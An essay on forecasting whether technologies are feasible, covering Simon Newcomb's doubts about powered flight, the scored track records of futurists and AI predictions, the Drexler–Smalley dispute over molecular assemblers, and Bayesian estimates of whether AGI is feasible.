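Before there were aeroplanes, people argued that a machine should be able to fly because a bird is a physical system that flies, much as people now argue that a machine could have general intelligence because a brain does. The best-known critic of the argument from birds was Simon Newcomb, an astronomer and one of the most famous American scientists of his day. He published "The Outlook for the Flying-Machine" on 22 October 1903, two weeks after Samuel Langley's piloted machine had fallen into the Potomac River and eight weeks before Wilbur and Orville Wright flew. Newcomb is now a standard example of an expert who declared something impossible just before somebody did it, but his claims were narrower than that.

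### What Newcomb claimed

Newcomb (1901) gave no yes-or-no answer to the question in his title, *Is the Airship Coming?* He thought that a great discovery, such as a way to control gravity, might one day make flight easy, but that nobody could know whether it would come. He was much more doubtful about what inventors could do without one, and wrote that a machine able to carry even one man from place to place would require "the discovery of some new metal or some new force". He expected a watchmaker to build the first successful flyer, which would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

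He mainly objected to the inference "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible". He thought it especially weak for problems that people had worked on for centuries without success. In 1800, he argued, anyone would have predicted the flying machine, which still had not arrived, but nobody would have predicted the railway or the telephone.

The 1903 article has similar qualifications. Newcomb thought it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would find natural forces able to carry people between continents faster than a bird, according to the original wording in Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes*. The 1906 reprint, a chapter of Newcomb's *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, has "not impossible" instead of "quite likely".

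In his strongest statement, also in the reprint, he wrote that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces could make a practical machine for flying long distances, and that this had been demonstrated as completely as any physical fact could be. He then allowed for exceptions, such as a material a hundred times as strong as steel together with a new force to use it.

Newcomb therefore denied that flight was feasible with the means of his time, but he did not deny that it was possible in principle. Even his limited claim was false. In October 1905, before the reprint appeared, the Wrights flew about 24 miles in one flight without any new metal or force.

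Newcomb also compared flight with squaring the circle. Mathematicians had proved that nobody can construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only an unmarked ruler and compasses, but that proof covers only those tools. Trisecting an angle, another of his examples, is also impossible with those tools in general, but becomes possible if the ruler has two marks on it. Newcomb had no comparable proof covering every machine that engineers could make from known materials, and he acknowledged in 1903 that his conclusion did not necessarily follow from past experience.

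### The scaling argument

Newcomb based his main physical argument on the fact that doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four. He concluded that small machines have the advantage and that there might be no size at which one could carry a person.

Let L be the machine's length, W its weight, S its wing area and v its speed. For a fixed shape, and wings at a fixed angle to the air,

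W = aL³, S = bL², lift = cSv²

where a, b and c are constants. The machine flies level when its lift equals its weight, so cbL²v² = aL³, which gives

v = √(aL/bc)

The speed a flying machine needs to stay in the air grows as the square root of its length. Newcomb's scaling argument leaves out speed, although he had explained earlier in the same article that a sloping plane can carry any weight if it moves fast enough.

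He imagined a tiny machine that could carry a button. If the machine weighs half as much as the button, a version twice as long could carry two buttons at the same speed, and a version four times as long could not lift itself. But if the speed increases with the square root of the length, the larger versions could carry 8 and 64 buttons, respectively.

The power needed to fly is drag multiplied by speed. For a given shape and wing angle, drag is roughly a fixed fraction of weight, so the power needed per pound of aircraft grows in proportion to speed. The table compares the Wright Flyer of December 1903 with an imaginary model one tenth as long. The National Park Service's *The Wright Flyer* gives the Flyer's speed and power, and The Museum of Flight's *Wright 1903 Flyer Replica* gives its wing area and loaded weight. The model's figures follow from the formulas.

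| | Model | Wright Flyer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 2.1 ft | 21 ft | 10 |
| Wing area | 5.1 sq ft | 510 sq ft | 100 |
| Loaded weight | 0.75 lb | 750 lb | 1,000 |
| Speed | 9.8 mph | 31 mph | 3.2 |
| Power | 0.0038 hp | 12 hp | 3,200 |
| Power per pound of aircraft | 0.005 hp | 0.016 hp | 3.2 |

A machine ten times longer thus has to fly about 3.2 times as fast and needs about 3.2 times as much power for each pound it weighs. An engine with more power per pound could meet this requirement, but a larger version of the same engine could not. Newcomb estimated that an engine of twice the size would give between four and eight times the power, while a flying machine of twice the size needs about 11 times as much. By 1903 inventors had better engines. The Wrights' engine weighed 170 pounds, or about 14 pounds per horsepower. The petrol engine in Langley's machine, whose failure prompted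 Newcomb's article, produced about 52 horsepower and weighed roughly 200 pounds, or 4 pounds per horsepower.

Lifting 750 pounds straight up at 31 miles an hour would take 62 horsepower. An aeroplane only has to overcome drag, so 12 horsepower is enough if its lift is a little more than five times its drag. In practice the ratio must be somewhat higher, because propellers waste some power. The Wrights achieved this after testing wing shapes in a wind tunnel.

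Larger machines are also harder to make strong enough. If the design stays the same, the load on each square inch of the structure grows in proportion to the length, so a machine ten times longer has to withstand ten times the stress. Alexander Graham Bell pointed out that an inventor could in effect combine many small machines, and Newcomb agreed that his law applied only to "the same model throughout". This concession took away most of the argument's force, because inventors could change the design when they built a larger machine. In 1901 Newcomb had wished for a stiff, light metal sheet 20 metres square, which is more than eight times the Flyer's wing area. The Wrights instead stretched cloth over wooden frames and braced them with struts and wires.

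Modern aircraft obey the scaling law too. A fully loaded Boeing 747 weighs about 150 pounds for each square foot of wing, roughly 100 times as much as the Flyer. It should therefore need ten times the Flyer's speed, or about 310 miles an hour near the ground. Flaps on its wings increase lift and let it take off more slowly than that, but its takeoff speed is still very high.

### Evidence that Newcomb overlooked

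Newcomb asked how a man moving through the air at several hundred feet per second could stop without being killed. He got this speed by assuming a plane only ten feet square with a slight slope. The Flyer had five times that area and flew at about 45 feet per second through the air. On its first flight it covered 120 feet in 12 seconds, a ground speed of only about 10 feet per second, because it was flying into a strong headwind.

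He also doubted that anyone had designed a workable way of landing, even on paper, although glider pilots had been landing for years. Otto Lilienthal made about 2,000 glides in Germany before a crash killed him in 1896. Octave Chanute, an American engineer who ran glider trials, wrote in *Chanute Experiments* that his pilots needed only small movements to keep control, except when landing. Chanute recommended testing full-sized machines with a pilot aboard, since models seldom flew the same way twice.

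Newcomb's forecast about the watchmaker was already out of date when he made it. In 1896, one of Langley's unpiloted steam-powered models, weighing about 25 pounds, had flown more than half a mile.

The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908) reported that Newcomb now accepted that flight was practicable but denied that it would matter for commerce. He argued that aeroplanes could not stop in the air for repairs and that an airship would have to be half a mile long to compete with a steamship. He was wrong about aeroplanes, because they can glide down if an engine fails and their engines became very reliable. His correct forecast that airships would not take over the steamships' trade is rarely quoted.

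### What birds proved

Newcomb had a good answer to people who said that we must be able to fly because birds do. A bird is controlled by its own brain, which weighs very little, whereas a flying machine has to carry a pilot of about 150 pounds, more than any flying bird weighs. "The example of the bird does not prove that man can fly," he wrote. Birds proved that heavier-than-air flight breaks no law of nature, but not that anyone could build a machine to carry a person with the engines and materials of 1903. The brain is a closer match for AGI in this respect, since it already does everything an AGI would have to do.

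The newspaper article *A Flying Machine* repeats an argument against flying machines that the geologist Joseph Le Conte made in 1888. Le Conte argued that natural selection had been perfecting birds for ages and had never produced one heavier than about fifty pounds that could fly. He thought no engineer could do better, pound for pound, and that a machine with its fuel and pilot would weigh several hundred pounds, so he concluded that a flying machine was impossible.

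This argument mistakes the weight of the heaviest living bird for a physical limit on flight. The extinct bird *Argentavis* weighed perhaps 150 pounds, and some flying reptiles weighed more. Natural selection can also only produce animals that fly by muscle power and can grow, feed and breed, while an engineer can use a petrol engine and a propeller. An example from nature can show that at least this much is possible, but it does not set an upper limit.

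### Clarke's first law and the selection of examples

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke used Newcomb as an example in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). In the same book, he stated what people now call Clarke's first law: if a distinguished but elderly scientist says that something is possible, he is almost certainly right, but if he says that it is impossible, he is very probably wrong. Newcomb, who was 68 in October 1903, fits the description.

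Clarke supported the law with examples rather than a count, and the examples people remember are not a fair sample. Suppose scientists call 1,000 ideas impossible and are right about 980 of them. Inventors eventually give up on those 980, and nobody writes about them. The 20 mistakes go into books, and anyone who knows the subject only from those books will think the sceptics were always wrong.

As with Landgrebe and Smith's claim about AGI, one success refutes a sceptic who says "never", but no number of failures proves the sceptic right. Someone who says it will happen one day would be proved right by a success, and failures can't refute them because it could still happen later. Over time, refuted sceptics will accumulate and very few believers will be refuted, so we should expect to see the pattern Clarke's law describes even if both groups have equally good judgement.

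Lists of bad predictions are selected in the same way. Scientific American published one that includes doubts about telephones, computers and communications satellites, all of which succeeded. Some famous remarks are also quoted without their context. William Preece, chief engineer of the British Post Office, supposedly dismissed the telephone because Britain had plenty of messenger boys. But according to Digital Trends' *Top 10 Bad Tech Predictions*, he believed strongly in the telephone and had demonstrated one to British scientists. Today in Science History reports no known source for another common quotation, in which Newcomb calls flight "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible".

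Sceptics who turned out to be right are easy to find. Newcomb's 1901 article describes an expedition, paid for by Congress, that tried to make rain in Texas by exploding dynamite in the sky. Scientists who called the idea absurd were ridiculed at the time, but they were right. According to a blog post by the bookseller John Ptak, Scientific American in 1848 called flying machines and perpetual motion "very old and unfortunate acquaintances". The magazine was right about perpetual motion but wrong about flight. Newcomb's mistake therefore does not show whether the sceptics are right in a new case. The story of his mistake also appears in *Historical Perspective*, on a website named after Johann Bessler's supposed perpetual-motion wheel.

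Optimists' mistakes also tend to be forgotten, though less completely. Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, describes *The Future That Never Was*, a collection of forecasts from Popular Mechanics between 1902 and 1969, and notes that only some of them failed spectacularly. A fair assessment has to start with forecasts chosen without regard to whether they came true.

### Forecasts scored as a group

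In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) scored the whole list using independent ratings from eight experts, on a scale from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that seemed baffling. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) explains that a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45 per cent met this standard. The experts gave some of their best ratings to the widespread use of computers in business and to satellite broadcasts received at home, and some of their worst to human hibernation and to mining with nuclear explosives.

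Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list. They may not have meant a 90 to 95 per cent success rate, but Muehlhauser gives a good reason to think they did. They added a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have accepted odds of up to five to one. They must have thought the 100 innovations on the main list were more likely than these, so they should have expected more than 83 per cent of the 100 to arrive on time.

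About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with half or fewer in every other field. Albright attributes the difference to steady trends in computing, where costs were already falling and capabilities rising in 1967 and continued to do so. The economist John Kay similarly writes that someone who projected the rate of progress of the mid-1960s forward would have expected too much in almost every field except electronics.

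Albright's scores measure whether a predicted innovation had arrived by 2000, not whether it was possible. His scale has a separate rating, "not yet", for forecasts that might still come true, so a success rate of 45 per cent doesn't mean that the other 55 per cent were infeasible.

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) describes a study he commissioned from the consultancy Arb Research. He wanted forecasters who had not become famous by being right, so he chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb collected 475 files covering about a third of their non-fiction, extracted the predictions and paid contractors to help score them. Each prediction also received a difficulty rating from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something with no trend to go on. Nearly all the predictions were for at least 30 years ahead.

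Asimov and Clarke each got about half of their forecasts right, and Heinlein got about 35 per cent. Karnofsky calls the overall record fine, and Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, calls it neither great nor terrible. Karnofsky had an interest in the answer, because he was arguing that people should take long-range forecasts about AI seriously. He acknowledges that nobody knows what score would count as good. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were very easy, such as that there would be no time travel. He also predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that they would have found it.

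Dan Luu found much lower accuracy in *Futurist predictions*, where he scored people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Patrick Dixon was right 10 per cent of the time, Ray Kurzweil 7 per cent and Michio Kaku 3 per cent. An admirer of Kurzweil had scored the same list of his predictions at 86 per cent. The score therefore depends heavily on how generously the judge reads vague statements.

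Luu found that the better forecasters knew a particular field deeply and learned from their mistakes, while the poor ones applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to everything. He picked the better forecasters from memory, and he warns that this could bias the comparison. Newcomb still fits the pattern, because he knew a great deal of mathematics and astronomy, but his articles show little familiarity with what glider pilots and engine builders had already done.

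Language models may make this kind of scoring less work. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a model extract and score the predictions in one newspaper article by Asimov. Ten of them matched predictions that Arb had found, and the model gave seven of the ten the same score as Arb. One article is too small a sample to show that the method is reliable, and the model's scores could be too generous or too strict in the same way as the human judges' scores.

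### Forecasts about AI

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. The dates spanned many decades, but more than a third fell roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction. That range is convenient for forecasters because it is soon enough to interest readers but far enough away that the forecaster may have retired by then. The collection also has a selection bias, since people who expect AI soon are more likely to publish a date than people who expect it in 300 years or never.

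Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and many people repeated this. In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts traced the finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The collection therefore does not show that expertise is useless for forecasting AI, though the predicted dates differ so widely that most must be badly wrong.

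In 2014, Stuart Armstrong and his colleagues, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, examined five famous AI predictions. One came from the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field of AI its name. The organisers expected that a carefully chosen group could make significant progress in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. They were leading experts, but they were far too optimistic. Another prediction came from an outsider, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued in 1965 that the methods of the day would soon stall because they could not handle ambiguity and context. Armstrong and his colleagues judged that he had been largely right about those methods. They concluded that AI experts are generally overconfident and that explicit models do better than unaided expert judgement.

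Dreyfus's success is evidence only about the programs of the 1960s. Failed promises are also limited evidence. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. That had not happened by 1968, and a sceptic would have been right to distrust their dates. But the missed deadline did not show that a machine could never do it, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

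## The dispute over molecular assemblers

A molecular assembler is a device, proposed by the American engineer K. Eric Drexler, that would build objects by moving reactive molecules into exact positions. People who expected flying machines in 1903 could point to birds and to a few thousand glides. Those who expected assemblers in the 1990s also had an example from nature, along with a book of detailed physical calculations, but no one has built an assembler. The chemist Richard Smalley became the best-known critic of the idea.

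### Drexler's proposal

In 1981 Drexler argued that people who learned to design proteins could use them to make machinery that positions reactive groups of atoms precisely. He popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986). According to the Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*, he expected assemblers to bond atoms together "in virtually any stable pattern". His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), based on his doctoral thesis at MIT, has chapters on friction, radiation damage, bearings, motors and cooling. Between the two books, the design changed from swarms of microscopic assemblers to a desktop factory the size of a microwave oven, as the Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology* describes.

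Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid and let random collisions bring them together. In Drexler's mechanosynthesis, a machine brings them together instead. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) includes Drexler's example of how a tool could add carbon to an object.

1. The tool holds a reactive carbon atom by a double bond.
2. It pushes the atom into a strained double bond at a chosen place on the object.
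3. It twists through a quarter turn, which breaks one half of its own double bond.
4. It pulls away, which breaks the other half and leaves the atom behind.

*A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) lists the capabilities that Drexler claimed were physically possible. They include positioning molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), performing a million operations per second with each device, and making a kilogram of product in under 10⁴ seconds (about three hours).

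These figures are more plausible than they sound. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. An arm that placed one atom per operation would place 10¹⁰ in three hours, so the factory would need 5 × 10¹⁵ arms to place them all in that time. The arm in *Nanosystems* has about four million atoms. If these were all carbon, all the arms together would weigh less than half a gram, though the rest of the factory would weigh far more. The high speed follows from how motion scales with size, since a part one millionth as long, moving at the same speed, can repeat its motion a million times as often.

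Heat is a more serious problem, because it keeps molecules shaking and can knock a part out of place. Drexler (2013), in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, therefore calls for energy barriers that are typically above 50kT, where kT is a measure of thermal energy at temperature T. A part held by a barrier of height E slips at a rate of roughly

f × e^(−E/kT)

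where f is the number of times it vibrates per second, about 10¹³. With a barrier of 30kT, it slips about once a second. With 50kT, it slips about once in 16 years. But a factory with 10¹⁵ such parts would still have about two million slips a second, so it would also need spare parts and ways to contain errors. Drexler's design includes both.

### The ribosome

Drexler's example from nature is the ribosome, the molecular machine that makes proteins in every living cell. It reads a strand of RNA three letters at a time. Each triplet selects a carrier molecule with a particular amino acid attached, and the ribosome holds that amino acid against the end of the growing protein until the two bond. A bacterial ribosome consists of about 55 proteins and several RNA molecules, and these parts can assemble themselves in a test tube.

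The ribosome shows that a molecular machine can follow instructions, position reactive molecules and make parts for more machines like itself. But a ribosome works in water and can only link about 20 kinds of building block into chains, which then fold by themselves. Drexler's factory would build stiff three-dimensional objects in a vacuum, from materials such as diamond. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who support his ideas, write in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that recent critics accept biological machines but argue that machines for non-biological materials are fundamentally different. The ribosome's existence doesn't settle that argument, because a ribosome does only part of what an assembler would have to do.

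### Exploratory engineering

The calculations were meant to cover the rest. Drexler calls his method exploratory engineering, or theoretical applied science. Like Deutsch's claim about what physical law permits, it concerns what people could build with the right knowledge, but it deals with particular designs. The designer uses only well-understood physics, allows large safety margins and tries to show that a machine would achieve at least a certain level of performance. If a rod might bear anything from 5 to 10 units of force, the design should work even if it bears only 4. According to an article on the website Nanotechnology Now, a designer can also reject whole classes of device at once, such as any that would violate the second law of thermodynamics.

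This standard of evidence is stricter than analogy but less strict than experiment. The designer does not have to say how to build the machine, and Drexler chose designs that are easy to analyse over ones that are easy to make. A small error in the estimated forces between atoms hardly affects a stiff, diamond-like part, but it can ruin a prediction of how a protein will fold. Using stiff parts therefore makes his calculations more reliable but lengthens the route to the machine, because, as Drexler acknowledges, these structures will be among the hardest to synthesise.

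The physicist Richard Jones, a critic of the proposal, writes in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* that the book has no obvious errors that would quickly invalidate it, and that its proposals "do not obviously break physical laws". He still sees difficulties and thinks a nanotechnology that borrowed the working principles of cells might also succeed. In *Is Molecular Nanotechnology "Scientific"?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky declines to call the belief that a nanofactory is possible scientific until someone has built one. He points out that nobody has calculated the behaviour of a whole factory atom by atom, and that abstract reasoning from the best available theories sometimes goes wrong.

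### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow cages of carbon atoms. *Engines of Creation* had started his interest in nanotechnology. In his 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he asked how soon Drexler's tiny robots would appear and answered "never" in the subtitle. The following argument comes from long extracts of the article that Finney (2001) copied to a mailing list.

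1. The bonds of an atom depend on the exact positions of all the atoms around it, so a robot that inserts one atom must control the others too.
2. The robot therefore needs a separate arm for each of them.
3. The space is only about a nanometre across, and the arms' fingers consist of atoms themselves, so they will not all fit. Smalley called this the fat fingers problem.
4. The atom will also stick to the fingers that carry it, so the robot will often be unable to release it in the right place. This is the sticky fingers problem.

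Smalley concluded that self-replicating mechanical nanobots are "simply not possible in our world".

Drexler answered that assemblers "neither have nor need" such fingers. The atoms in a molecule already hold one another in place, so a machine can move the whole molecule by one end and doesn't have to grip each atom during the reaction. This answers step 2, which the fat fingers problem depends on. The argument does rule out a robot that grips every atom separately, and Drexler agreed that nobody could build one.

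Drexler called Smalley's version of his proposal a straw man. That complaint is fair with respect to his technical papers, which describe positioning reactive molecules from 1981 onwards. But in *Engines of Creation* he promised a technology that "will handle individual atoms and molecules with control and precision", so readers of the popular book could easily imagine a robot picking up atoms. In a document published by Open Philanthropy (2015), Drexler asks people to distinguish the proposals in his two books from each other and from those of other enthusiasts.

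The sticky fingers problem is a plausibility argument. Whether a tool can release an atom depends on whether the atom bonds more strongly to the tool or to the object, which varies from one reaction to another. Smalley wrote only that release would "often" be impossible, which is not enough to show that it always is. There was also experimental evidence against the stronger claim. Rintamaki describes how IBM researchers dragged 35 xenon atoms across a very cold nickel surface in 1990 to spell the company's name. In 2003 a Japanese group used the tip of a microscope to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back.

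### Water and the control of reactions

The two men then argued by letter in the December 2003 Chemical & Engineering News feature that Baum introduced. Drexler had compared assemblers to enzymes and ribosomes, so Smalley asked where the water was. Enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, he wrote, so they can't make anything that water would destroy, and biology never produces a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel.

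Drexler replied that his factories contain no enzymes or living cells, and that conveyors and positioning devices do what the liquid does in ordinary chemistry. He added that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond, sometimes by depositing vapour on a surface. In a letter of June 2004, reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, he said that no scientist had been willing to endorse the claim that controlled synthesis requires water. Smalley was wrong even about enzymes, because Alexander Klibanov had shown in the 1980s that some of them work in organic solvents with almost no water.

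Smalley made a better objection in his last letter. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will usually produce some reaction, but mostly not the one you want. Many atoms move at once during a reaction, and a robot arm controls only a few of these movements. He had never seen a convincing argument that the list of reactions that would work reliably was anything but "a very, very short list". Drexler answered that if a reaction goes wrong, a designer could choose different molecules or positions, or make something else. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't show that enough reactions work reliably to build a factory.

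| Smalley's objection | What kind of argument it was |
|---|---|
| Fat fingers | Sound against a robot that grips every atom, which Drexler's technical work had not proposed |
| Sticky fingers | Plausibility argument, with experiments against its general form |
| Enzymes need water | Aimed at a design Drexler had not proposed, and false as a general claim |
| Too few reactions would work reliably | Plausibility argument that only experiments can settle |

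None of these was a proof that assemblers are impossible. Smalley also claimed that Drexler had tacitly admitted the idea could not work by failing to provide a working strategy, but an engineer can lack a method for building something that is possible. The New Atlantis (2004) wrote that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's version of nanotechnology, which could lead readers to the opposite mistake of concluding that it would work. A design can survive criticism for a dozen years because nobody has tried to build it.

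### The National Research Council's verdict

In his letters, Drexler had called for an independent scientific review. Two days after they were published, a law of 3 December 2003 required a review of a narrower question, whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible for manufacturing. The resulting National Research Council report, *A Matter of Size*, appeared in 2006. Its chapter "Molecular Self-Assembly" also discusses systems that could build complex products with molecular precision.

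In self-assembly, molecules drift until they fit together, as they do in a snowflake. The committee found this feasible for materials and moderately complex devices, but noted that simple self-assembly cannot correct errors. If each part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being added incorrectly, about 90 per cent of objects with 1,000 parts will be perfect, but only about one in 22,000 objects with 100,000 parts will be. More complex products therefore need a process that detects or prevents mistakes, like those in cells and factories.

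The committee accepted that the technical arguments for Drexler's proposal used established science. It agreed that people could calculate, in theory, how complex and how nearly perfect the products might be. But it said nobody could reliably predict what range of reactions the proposed systems would achieve, what their error rates, speed and energy efficiency would be, or which research path would lead to them. It added that showing a structure would be stable "does not tell one how to build it".

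The committee compared the work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket and with studies of space elevators, cables that would carry loads into orbit. Rockets reached space within about 40 years of Tsiolkovsky's paper, but nobody has built a space elevator. Both ideas had respectable calculations behind them, so we cannot tell from such calculations whether anyone will build an assembler.

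The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce demonstrations that tested the abstract models and guided the long-term vision, but it did not specify a particular experiment. It also asked for "proof-of-principle" studies of key components that would be useful in themselves. Drexler cited this review in a 2013 article when he wrote that conservative analysis "shows" that high-throughput manufacturing of this kind can work. The committee had been more cautious, since throughput depends on the speeds and error rates that it considered unpredictable.

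### Missed dates and later progress

Exploratory engineering cannot show when a technology will arrive, but Drexler gave dates anyway. In the early 1990s he said that 15 years would not be surprising for major applications. Elon University has a record of his 1993 forecast that devices would shrink to molecular dimensions around 2015, so that a million 1993 supercomputers could fit in a pocket. A good smartphone in 2015 was roughly as fast as one or a few of them. Drexler's forecasts were too early, which fits the first half of a remark by Smalley that Drexler had quoted in his first letter to him. Smalley had said that scientists who call something possible probably underestimate how long it will take, and that those who call it impossible are probably wrong.

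Some of the steps he hoped would lead to an assembler have succeeded. The National Research Council described a 2004 experiment in which researchers used a microscope tip to choose the sites where single phosphorus atoms entered a silicon crystal. In 2025 the Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing reported an 11-qubit quantum processor made by a similar method. This is atomically precise fabrication, but it uses a large laboratory instrument to place atoms in a flat layer rather than to build a machine.

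Two groups in Munich have made moving parts from DNA. In 2018 they built an arm that electric fields can steer, and in 2022 a rotary motor of folded DNA. In 2013 David Leigh's group in Manchester made a small molecular machine that joins three amino acids in a set order, a very simple artificial ribosome. The machine takes hours to add each amino acid, while a bacterial ribosome adds 15 to 20 a second.

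Protein design, the route Drexler suggested in 1981, has advanced further. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler argues that AI has reopened the way to his kind of nanotechnology, though he says readers can largely set the prospect aside for present purposes. His argument is another forecast, and nobody has yet built that kind of nanotechnology by this route.

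Rintamaki divides that route into five stages: any mechanosynthesis at all, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler, and an object large enough to see. In 2024 he considered only the first stage well established. A 2008 theoretical study had described a minimal set of tools for building diamond, but he found no published experiments that directly followed up on it.

The dispute is therefore only partly settled. Smalley was wrong that sticky atoms or the lack of water rule out mechanical chemistry. It is still unknown whether enough reactions work reliably and fast enough to build a factory. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) found no consensus on feasibility, and the experiments since then have not tested a complete system.

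### What slow progress shows

The assembler shows that even a careful calculation of how a finished machine would perform is little help in estimating the cost of developing it. Intermediate steps that work, such as a small structure that a machine has built correctly a thousand times in a row, are better evidence of whether a technology is feasible in practice. The National Research Council asked for demonstrations for the same reason.

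The harder people have tried to build a technology, the more a lack of progress should count against it. According to Rintamaki, the American nanotechnology programme spent almost all its money on Smalley's kind of research, chemistry at small scales, rather than on Drexler's machines. Drexler complained in 2003 that work on his goal was being held back because people believed it was infeasible. If he was right, the claim of impossibility helped cause the lack of results that people later cited as evidence for it.

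Suppose someone in 1992 thought there was a 50 per cent chance that assemblers were feasible in practice. Suppose also that a small, poorly funded effort had a 30 per cent chance of producing one by now if they were feasible. The failure to produce one should then lower that person's estimate of feasibility from 50 per cent to about 41 per cent. If a huge, well-funded programme with a 90 per cent chance of success, given feasibility, had failed in the same period, the estimate should fall to about 9 per cent.

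## Putting a probability on whether general intelligence is feasible

Many people have published probabilities for artificial general intelligence like the ones in the last calculation about assemblers. These numbers are bound to be rough. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on AI risk, argues that this is normal in risk management, where probabilities are often imprecise, contested and based on experts' qualitative judgements. The engineers who warned about the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials to consult either. But a rough number is more useful than a word such as "unlikely", because other people can check whether it is consistent with the author's other beliefs.

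### Possible, ever built, and built by a certain date

People who estimate the probability of AGI often mix up whether it is possible in principle, whether anyone will ever build it, and whether anyone will build it by a given year. Suppose someone gives a 95 per cent chance that AGI is possible, an 80 per cent chance that people will eventually build it if it is possible, and a 30 per cent chance that they will build it by 2040 if they ever build it. These figures imply a 76 per cent chance that people will build AGI at some point and a 23 per cent chance that they will build it by 2040. A newspaper could truthfully report that this person thinks AGI by 2040 is unlikely, and readers might take that as doubt about whether AGI is possible at all.

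Feasibility in practice comes somewhere between the first two questions, because people might be able to build AGI and decide not to.

### What the absence of a proof is worth

The value of a piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it would be if a claim were true than if it were false. The ratio of these two probabilities is the likelihood ratio. If F is the claim that AGI is feasible and E is the evidence, Bayes' rule says that

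P(F|E) / P(not F|E) = [P(F) / P(not F)] × [P(E|F) / P(E|not F)]

The left side is the odds on F after seeing the evidence. The first bracket is the odds before, and the second is the likelihood ratio.

If AGI is feasible, no valid proof that it is infeasible can exist, so we are certain not to have one. If AGI is infeasible, we would probably still have no proof, because researchers cannot prove even modest lower bounds for well-defined problems such as SAT, and AGI has no agreed mathematical definition. If we put the probability of having no proof in the second case at 99 per cent, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.99, or about 1.01. Someone who started with a 50 per cent probability that AGI is feasible should move to about 50.3 per cent.

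To move from 50 to 67 per cent, this person would have to believe that if AGI were infeasible, mathematicians would have had an even chance of proving it by now, and nothing in the history of lower bounds supports that belief.

Refuting a claimed proof that AGI is impossible is also only weak evidence that AGI is feasible, since people would publish flawed proofs either way. A reader who became more sceptical because of the Ingenia theorem should undo that change after learning of the mistake, but has little reason to raise their estimate beyond that.

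Sceptics sometimes point out that nobody has proved AGI possible. The most likely proof would be a working machine, so this amounts to saying that no undisputed AGI exists yet. If AGI, assuming it is feasible, had a 20 per cent chance of being built by now, its absence should lower an estimate that it is feasible from 50 per cent to about 44 per cent.

Some evidence would count for much more, such as a machine running a shop for a year as well as human managers did in a fair test. If this had a 30 per cent chance of happening by now in a world where AGI is feasible, and a 1 per cent chance in a world where it is not, the likelihood ratio would be 30, and seeing it happen would raise an estimate of 50 per cent to about 97 per cent. A second shop run by the same machine would add much less, because a machine that has managed one shop can probably manage another, whether or not AGI is feasible.

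### Allowing for mistakes in an argument

Now suppose that somebody publishes a proof that AGI is impossible and nobody can find anything wrong with it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for such cases. If X is an event and A is the statement that an argument about X is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The argument provides only P(X|A), the probability of the event if the argument is sound. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report gives the chance of a catastrophe as one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed and that, if it is, the chance of the catastrophe is one in 1,000. The reader's overall probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about 1,000 times as high as the report's.

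For a proof that AGI is impossible, P(X|A) is zero. A reader who is 90 per cent confident in the proof, and would otherwise give AGI an 80 per cent chance, should still give it

0 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

or 8 per cent. With 99 per cent confidence in the proof, the figure is 0.8 per cent.

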